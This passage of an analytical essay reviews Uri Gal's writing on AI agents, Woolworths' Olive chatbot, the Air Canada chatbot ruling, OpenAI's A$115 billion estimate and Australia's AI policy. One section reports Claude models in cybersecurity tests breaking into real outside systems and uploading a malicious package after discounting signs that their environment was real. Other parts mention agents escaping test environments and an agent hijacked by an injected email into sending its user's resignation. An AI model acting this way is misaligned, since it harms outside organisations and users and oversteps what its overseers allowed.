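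The successor can do more than Atlas could. Its browser logs into accounts and downloads files, although OpenAI had listed a ban on downloads among the safeguards for Atlas's agent. OpenAI has also added a stricter protection called Lockdown Mode. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that it turns off the agent, live browsing and deep research, which leaves injected instructions fewer ways to steal data. People who want this protection have to give up the agent, which supports Gal's remark that every convenience feature is also a potential vulnerability.

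### A basket the shopper only has to approve

An agent can work against its user even when nobody has attacked it. In January 2026 Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, announced that Google's AI would enable its chatbot, Olive, to plan meals, read handwritten recipes and, with permission, put items in a customer's online basket. Customers would still approve and pay for every order.

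In an essay that the University of Sydney republished as *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026), Gal argued that the customer's approval matters less than it seems, because the system has made many of the real decisions before checkout. Shoppers who used to browse and compare products now review a selection the system has made. Gal calls this nudging, a way of steering people's choices that he and his colleagues had earlier described in the workplace. He considers it more powerful than advertising because people can recognise an advertisement and discount it.

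Suppose a father asks Olive for five dinners for a family of four for under $120, and it fills a basket with 30 items for $117. For eight of them, it chooses a brand on special offer when another brand would have done just as well for 90 cents less. That costs him an extra $7.20 a week, or about $374 a year. His daughter is allergic to prawns, so he removes them and approves the rest. Checking the basket lets him catch mistakes he can see, but to find the $7.20 he would have to do the work he gave Olive and compare all 30 items with products that aren't in the basket.

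The example depends on the software favouring promoted brands. Gal writes that Olive's priorities reflect promotions and commercial relationships rather than the customer's interests, but he offers no evidence of how it ranks products, and the new version had not yet launched. The same software could save the father money. iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* describes a demonstration in which Olive suggested cheaper alternatives to items in a cart and showed how much the shopper would save. Researchers could settle the question by requesting the same meal plan every week and comparing the price of each basket with that of the cheapest equivalents.

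The contrast with older selling methods is also too sharp. Supermarkets have long put profitable products at eye level, and few customers recognise a shelf as an advertisement. But a shopper in the aisle at least walks past the cheaper product on the bottom shelf, while someone using an agent may never see it.

Gal considers privacy an even greater concern, because grocery orders can reveal illness, religion, family structure and money troubles. Google says it does not train its models on customers' data, but Gal points out that it's unclear how long the companies keep household data or where else they use what they learn from it. Gal argues that consent gives people little protection because they usually give it once, while the profiling continues. The father might agree in July, when he just wants quick dinners. In September he asks for low-salt meals after a heart scare, and in November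 for dinners for one because his marriage has ended. Nobody asks for his consent again, although he is now disclosing things he probably wasn't thinking of in July. Asking before every inference would not help much, since people soon click through the requests without reading them. Limits on what a supermarket may infer or keep would protect him better, and Gal calls for boundaries on the use of household data.

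The shopping agent has arrived more gradually than Gal expected. Woolworths Group gave the new Olive to its staff first, then announced the upgrade for customers on 29 June 2026 in *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop*. The upgrade includes weekly meal plans and "smart swaps" to save money. In April, iTnews had reported that filling carts in advance was still an ambition.

### Olive's "mother" and Olive's prices

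In February 2026, before the upgrade, customers who phoned Woolworths reported that Olive asked for their date of birth and then began talking about its mother, who was born in the same year. It told one caller about her angry voice. Gal discussed these reports in an essay that the University of Sydney republished as *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). The essay also covers a complaint that Olive quoted wrong prices for basic groceries. When Gal asked Olive for the price of a product, it checked the stock and explained the pickup fees instead.

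A Woolworths spokesperson said that a staff member, not an AI, had written the remarks about the mother several years earlier as a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers, the technology journalist Cam Wilson reported. Gal explains that a caller's date of birth probably triggered a matching "fun fact", much as a choice on a telephone menu triggers a recording. Woolworths has since removed the lines. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode as happening "after Gemini upgrade", but the report it reproduces, CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026), places the customer rollout later in the year.

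Wrong prices are a different kind of fault. A large language model is trained on old text, so it lacks today's price of milk unless engineers connect it to a live database. Gal suggests that a weak connection could explain the errors, which is plausible but unconfirmed. OverSixty, an Australian site for older readers, reported only that Woolworths was looking into the problem.

Gal concludes from both faults, the scripted lines and the wrong prices, that something in development and oversight has broken down. The faults support that conclusion, since in each case the company apparently learned from outsiders what its assistant was telling customers, but they don't support the same conclusion about AI. The scripted lines would have sounded just as odd in a recorded phone message, and Woolworths fixed the problem by deleting them. Fixing the prices takes a reliable data connection and continual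 testing.

The price fault is also the only one that becomes more serious when a chatbot turns into an agent. If Olive planned the father's dinners from last week's prices, and five items had since gone up by a dollar each, his $117 basket would cost $122 and exceed his budget. The "mother" is better evidence for another point in the essay, about chatbots with personalities. Gal says customers tend to trust a friendly persona more than a plainly mechanical system, but are also more disappointed when it fails them.

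### The Air Canada ruling

Gal uses a Canadian case to show who should answer for such faults. An Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could book at full price after a death in the family and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Gal reports that the company called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but that the tribunal rejected this argument and ruled that the company "owns its outputs".

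In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, said that the airline is "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal did not say that Air Canada owns the chatbot's outputs, which would be a broader claim. The famous defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is partly the tribunal's paraphrase. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this was "in effect" what the airline was suggesting, and called it a remarkable submission.

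The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligently made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, and received the $650.88 difference plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

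The case has several limits for Gal's purposes. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, and it binds nobody in Australia. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it had used, so the error may have come from an old script, as Olive's lines about a mother did, rather than from a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms without submitting them, and a better-prepared company might do better.

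Gal could have made more use of one part of the tribunal's reasoning. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Olive's page warns that Olive may make mistakes and tells customers to check the product label. Gal says that such a warning is hard to reconcile with Woolworths' promotion of Olive as a trusted service, and on Rivers' reasoning it should not excuse a wrong price. But a company could argue that customers can't reasonably rely on a chatbot after a clear warning, and the tribunal did not have to decide that question. Gal ends the essay by advising consumers to double-check, which is sensible, but Rivers did not expect Moffatt to do so.

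### Whether a company owns what its system says and does

Gal's principle is that a business which puts a system in front of the public "owns what that system says and does". This goes further than the tribunal did. A company that had taken reasonable care could escape a claim for negligence, but under Gal's principle it would still be responsible for the mistake.

For a shop's own assistant, the stricter rule seems right. Woolworths chose Olive, profits from it and can test and correct it, while a customer can do none of this. Having to honour wrong prices would also give the company a reason to fix its database, and an honest mistake would usually cost it only a few dollars. In *Prof Uri Gal*, Gal's speaking agency, Saxton, advertises a talk on why nominal human oversight may protect organisations less than they assume. By the same logic, a customer who clicks "approve" should not take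 the blame for a badly filled basket.

The words "and does" are harder to apply. Moffatt's case concerned a statement made to a customer on the company's own website. In OpenAI's resignation example, a user gave the agent a harmless task, an outsider wrote the malicious email, and OpenAI supplied an agent that obeyed it. OpenAI could point to thousands of hours of testing and to its advice about limiting access, which might defeat a negligence claim. Gal's principle would make it pay anyway. One argument for this is that OpenAI can spread the cost over millions of users and, unlike the user, could have made the agent more resistant. An argument against it is that full liability for every attack might make companies withdraw useful agents or restrict them severely. In the October essay, Gal had asked lawmakers to define who is liable when agents "make mistakes or get manipulated", so he evidently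 did not think existing law had settled this.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

These essays describe harms to consumers, who may lose money, privacy or some control over their choices. In 2026, agents also broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. According to Reuters (December 2026), OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Those breaches were public by 27 September,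 the date of The AIMN's *Monash expert* (2026), a Monash University media release on whether engineers can constrain agents technically and which safeguards are needed when agents cross their boundaries.

The Claude models went too far with tasks that their testers had given them. No outsider had hijacked them, as happens in prompt injection, and no retailer was steering them towards a sale. The organisations they broke into had not installed or agreed to anything, and there was no checkout at which anyone could refuse, so Gal's advice to consumers could not have helped them.

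Gal's principle about ownership fits these incidents better than it fits Atlas, because the company that ran the test had no customer or attacker to share the blame with. The audit trail Gal proposed in 2025 would help investigators reconstruct what happened. But liability makes someone pay afterwards, which is of little use if the damage exceeds what any company could pay. Gal comes closest to discussing damage on this scale in the 2025 essay, which warns of "systemic risks" from billions of agents working under conflicting rules, though its examples are clashes in automated negotiations and agents unsuited to a user's culture. Gal appears to have made no public statement about the 2026 incidents or about catastrophic risk from AI.

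## Australia's AI policy and the influence of technology companies

Only a government can write the liability rules that Gal wants for AI agents, and in 2025 AI companies were giving the Australian government a lot of advice about rules. The most ambitious advice came in OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025), an "economic blueprint" published that July. It estimated the gain from AI at A$115 billion a year by 2030, or about A$3,925 per person. Its ten-point plan included tax incentives for businesses adopting AI and public investment in data centres.

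### How OpenAI reached A$115 billion

OpenAI took the figure from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), a report by Microsoft, which sells AI, and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the industry. Their analysts used a database of the tasks in each occupation to estimate that generative AI could automate 22 percent of the average worker's hours and assist with another 22 percent.

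Automating an hour of work creates value only if the worker does something else with that hour. If AI automates a share *x* of someone's hours, and the worker spends a share *t* of the freed time on other work, the analysts calculate the rise in output per hour as *xt* / (1 − *x*(1 − *t*)). With 10 percent of hours automated and 90 percent of that time reused, this is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9 percent. For hours in which AI assists the worker, the analysts assumed that the work would be better and worth 20 percent more in wages. They then added a smaller sum for new products and companies.

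To estimate how much of this automation employers would adopt by 2030, the analysts fitted a curve to the spread of the internet in Australia and moved its starting point to get three scenarios. The third column below multiplies each adoption rate by the 22 percent of hours that AI could automate.

| Adoption by 2030 | Share of suitable hours where AI is used | Share of all hours automated | Gain per year |
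|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13% | 2.9% | A$45 billion |
| Medium | 21% | 4.6% | A$75 billion |
| Fast | 33% | 7.3% | A$115 billion |

In every row, each percentage point of adoption is worth about A$3.5 billion, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed speed of adoption. Microsoft and the Tech Council called their numbers a guide to the potential benefit "rather than a definitive forecast". The Tech Council also told a New South Wales parliamentary committee in 2024 that the research had not been peer-reviewed. OpenAI cited only the fastest of the three scenarios and wrote that AI "is forecast to contribute" the full amount.

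However, the analysts assumed that AI in 2030 would be only about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023. Agents that operate a browser can already do more than that.

### Gal's reply

Gal answered on 31 July 2025 in an essay in The Conversation that the University of Sydney republished as *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). He called the evidence thin. For example, OpenAI says Australia is less productive than the United States because it has been slow to invest in digital technologies such as AI. Gal objects that OpenAI offers no evidence for this and ignores other causes, such as the mix of industries and the regulatory environment. He is right, because the source OpenAI cites is a set of productivity statistics, which can show a gap but not its cause.

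His other example is a pair of company stories in which OpenAI describes how the drug maker Moderna uses its tools to analyse vaccine-trial data and review contracts, and how the design company Canva built them into its software. Gal points out that neither story includes data on improved performance. OpenAI does give figures elsewhere in the blueprint, including a 15 percent rise in the productivity of customer-support agents and a 40 percent cut in the time people spend on writing tasks, so his criticism fits the company stories better than the whole document. But at least one of the blueprint's figures is wrong. OpenAI says AI can automate 25 percent of nursing tasks. According to the 2023 report it cites for this part of the blueprint, AI can assist with 25 percent and automate another 5 percent.

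Gal did not mention the nursing figure or the three scenarios, though the scenarios would have been his best evidence. He did mention that OpenAI had hired Kate Pounder as its local policy liaison, and that she was a former chief executive of the Tech Council and a former business partner of the assistant minister for the digital economy. Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030* shows that Pounder was running the Tech Council when it published the A$115 billion figure, which makes the connection closer than Gal noted.

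OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to check which figure it chose and what it requested alongside it, though that interest doesn't make the estimate false. The company's requests in the blueprint include government guarantees for AI infrastructure, wider access to public data and a copyright law updated "to accelerate AI development". OpenAI later funded a second report, which Information Age covered under a headline figure of A$142 billion. Several data-centre providers sat on the report's steering committee, according to IT Brief Australia.

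Gal also objects to the push for AI in schools. He cites early evidence that heavy use of AI tools may teach students to depend on them and skip the effort that builds critical thinking. He has a similar worry about employees losing practice at using their own judgement. He accepts tools that help teachers personalise lessons or spot gaps in learning, but rejects those that do students' thinking for them. The blueprint's proposal to automate attendance and reports would save teachers time without affecting students' learning. Its proposed real-time tutor could either make students work through problems or give them the answers, depending on how OpenAI designs it.

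### Why wide use can produce a small gain

Gal's main economic objection is about speed. He writes that about 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but that their use accounts for less than 5 percent of work hours and adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity. Those figures match the results of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which surveyed about 5,000 Americans in August 2024.

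The first number includes everyone who uses the technology for any purpose. Only 28 percent of employed people used it at work, and 11 percent used it there every day. The economists estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours, based on how often and how long people said they used it. They then assumed that it makes people 25 percent more productive at the tasks it helps with, the median result of five experiments.

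In an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, AI assists 140 of the 4,000 total hours at the top of the range. A 25 percent improvement on those 140 hours is equivalent to 35 extra hours of work, a gain of 0.875 percent. At the bottom of the range, the gain is 0.125 percent. The economists warned that results from small experiments may not carry over to the whole economy.

Gal concludes that AI may not spread much faster than earlier technologies and that its full effects may take decades to appear. The survey by Bick and colleagues only partly supports him. They found that 39.5 percent of adults had adopted generative AI two years after its first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for the internet. At work, they found that it had spread about as fast as the personal computer, but the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that it spread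 faster there too. That version also raises the estimated share of work hours assisted by generative AI in late 2024 to between 1 and 7 percent, so Gal's "less than 5%" is no longer a safe upper limit.

His argument that organisations adapt slowly holds up better. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Four out of five occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task has a rate above 70 percent among the people who do it. Workers seem to learn the tool on one obvious use and then try it on others, which takes time but suggests that use will deepen.

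According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed Americans using generative AI for work in a given week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. With the same assumed 25 percent improvement, 6.3 percent of hours would now yield a gain of about 1.6 percent, so Gal's figure of "less than 1%", which was fair in July 2025, is out of date.

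The hours saved can be compared only roughly with the 2023 scenarios, because the data are American. The US share was 2.2 percent in 2026, a little below the 2.9 percent projected for Australia in 2030 in the slow scenario. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share rose by about half a percentage point in the year to early 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 4.5 percent in 2030, close to the medium scenario and its estimate of A$75 billion. Growth would have to speed up markedly to reach OpenAI's A$115 billion. Better models might make that happen, but OpenAI did not argue this in the blueprint.

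Hours saved are an unreliable measure of output. The survey asks people to guess how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and an employee who finishes early may take a break instead of doing more work. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, such gains may not show up in productivity statistics right away. They are also very uneven. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, but about half of them saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20 percent.

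### Several suppliers instead of one

Gal writes that AI offers Australia real opportunities it "can't afford to squander", and asks the government to base its choices on independent analysis rather than companies' promises.

His most specific proposal is that Australia keep several suppliers of the data centres that run AI systems. He names Microsoft, Australia's NextDC and Amazon, which plans to spend A$20 billion in the country. A government that depends on one supplier has trouble regulating it, because the supplier can threaten to stop investing. Gal argues that with several suppliers, the government could impose common security standards and bargain for lower prices, greener power and quotas for local skills.

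The argument about bargaining is sound as long as the suppliers compete. They may not compete over regulation, because a rule that raises costs for all of them gives them a shared reason to oppose it, and they can jointly threaten to build in another country. Gal also hopes that diversity will keep computing power independent of foreign governments, but two of his three examples are American, so the suppliers' nationality matters more here than their number. Australia is not currently close to depending on one company, since OpenAI's own blueprint lists planned projects by five. Gal's proposal is mainly a warning against losing that diversity.

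### The National AI Plan and the guardrails it replaced

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Among other things, companies would have had to test their systems, make sure a person could intervene, tell people when AI was involved in a decision and give those affected a way to challenge it. If performance-scoring software had counted as high-risk, the guardrails would have legally required some of the transparency that Gal finds lacking at work.

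The government dropped the proposal on 2 December 2025, when it published its *National AI Plan* (2025). Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) lists the main parts as retraining and support for workers, investment in data centres, sharing the productivity gains, and criminal penalties for abuse such as deepfakes. The plan also provides for an AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology. In place of the guardrails, the government relies on existing law, which it considers strong and will update "case by case", according to the University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*

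Gal responded in a newspaper column, "The new National AI Plan gets the balance wrong". QOSHE, a site that indexes columnists, lists it in The Examiner on 5 December and in the Canberra Times on 6 December.

Other critics wanted binding duties. Digital Rights Watch called for separate AI legislation in its *Media Release* (2025). It welcomed the promises of stronger regulators, privacy reform and a say for workers, but called them aspirations rather than commitments. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that the Greens called the plan a "toothless tiger", while industry bodies praised it. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) was more favourable, saying the plan rightly put workers and communities at its centre and the government now had to act on it quickly.

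Academics at Gal's university also objected. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), the ethicist Rebecca Johnson found it surprising that the government would rely on existing laws just as AI was moving from chatbots to agents. She compared this to regulating drones with road rules. Her colleague Armin Chitizadeh argued that developers who build a system first may be unable to make it safe afterwards.

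The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* argues for the government's approach, which it calls "review and adapt". The Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, reasons that people can misuse AI almost anywhere, so every regulator and law has to be ready for it. It says the government should therefore check each law against AI harms and fill any gaps. The Commission thinks that trying to cover everything in one set of laws would be naive, and that the added complexity would discourage companies from adopting AI.

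The Air Canada case supports the Commission, because the tribunal made the airline pay without an AI statute. The example of the hijacked agent that sends its user's resignation gives the critics more support, since it is unclear which existing law would make anyone pay. Even Johnson's comparison partly supports the Commission, because Australia regulates drones within its existing aviation rules, through a part written specially for unmanned aircraft. But someone had to write that part, and "review and adapt" works only if the government fills gaps in the law about as fast as companies release new products.

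The guardrails would also have required testing beforehand, whereas negligence law only compensates people after they have been harmed. A government could do both by reviewing its existing laws and still requiring tests for a short list of dangerous uses.

By March 2026 the government had also scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, wrote that little more than "a single dot point" was left.

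### The government's new course in 2026

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech at the University of Sydney called "AI in Australia's Interest". The government's new approach includes an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and planned mandatory standards, so it has moved some way back towards binding rules. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes a government that believes it can enjoy the benefits of AI and cope with its pitfalls.

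Commentators were unimpressed for opposite reasons. The Capital Brief opinion piece *A data centre plan is not an Australian AI strategy* argued that regulating data centres and creating a new office would not be enough to secure the jobs and investment that AI could bring. Remeikis (2026), a political analyst at the Australia Institute think tank, doubted that the speech would change much even for data centres. She wrote that Australia has a history of letting industry agree to a policy before implementing it, and saw no sign of this changing. Her complaint resembles Gal's warning about letting Silicon Valley "write our digital future".

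There is no evidence that Gal influenced the government's new approach, though parts of it resemble what he asked for. Mandatory standards for data centres would fit his idea of common rules for all suppliers, but they would not stop one supplier from growing until the government depended on it. The Office of AI could produce the independent analysis he wants if it has its own economists and engineers, but it could also end up passing on company forecasts. Neither measure settles who is liable when someone hijacks an AI agent, what a supermarket may infer from a family's groceries, or which AI tools belong in a classroom.

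Parliament has set up a joint committee on AI, which has questioned Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian on 7 October 2026 that it was disappointing that the committee "didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied those questions. Members can find some hard questions in public documents, such as why OpenAI presented the fastest of three scenarios as the forecast, though Duniam had a point, since outside experts can help a committee prepare.
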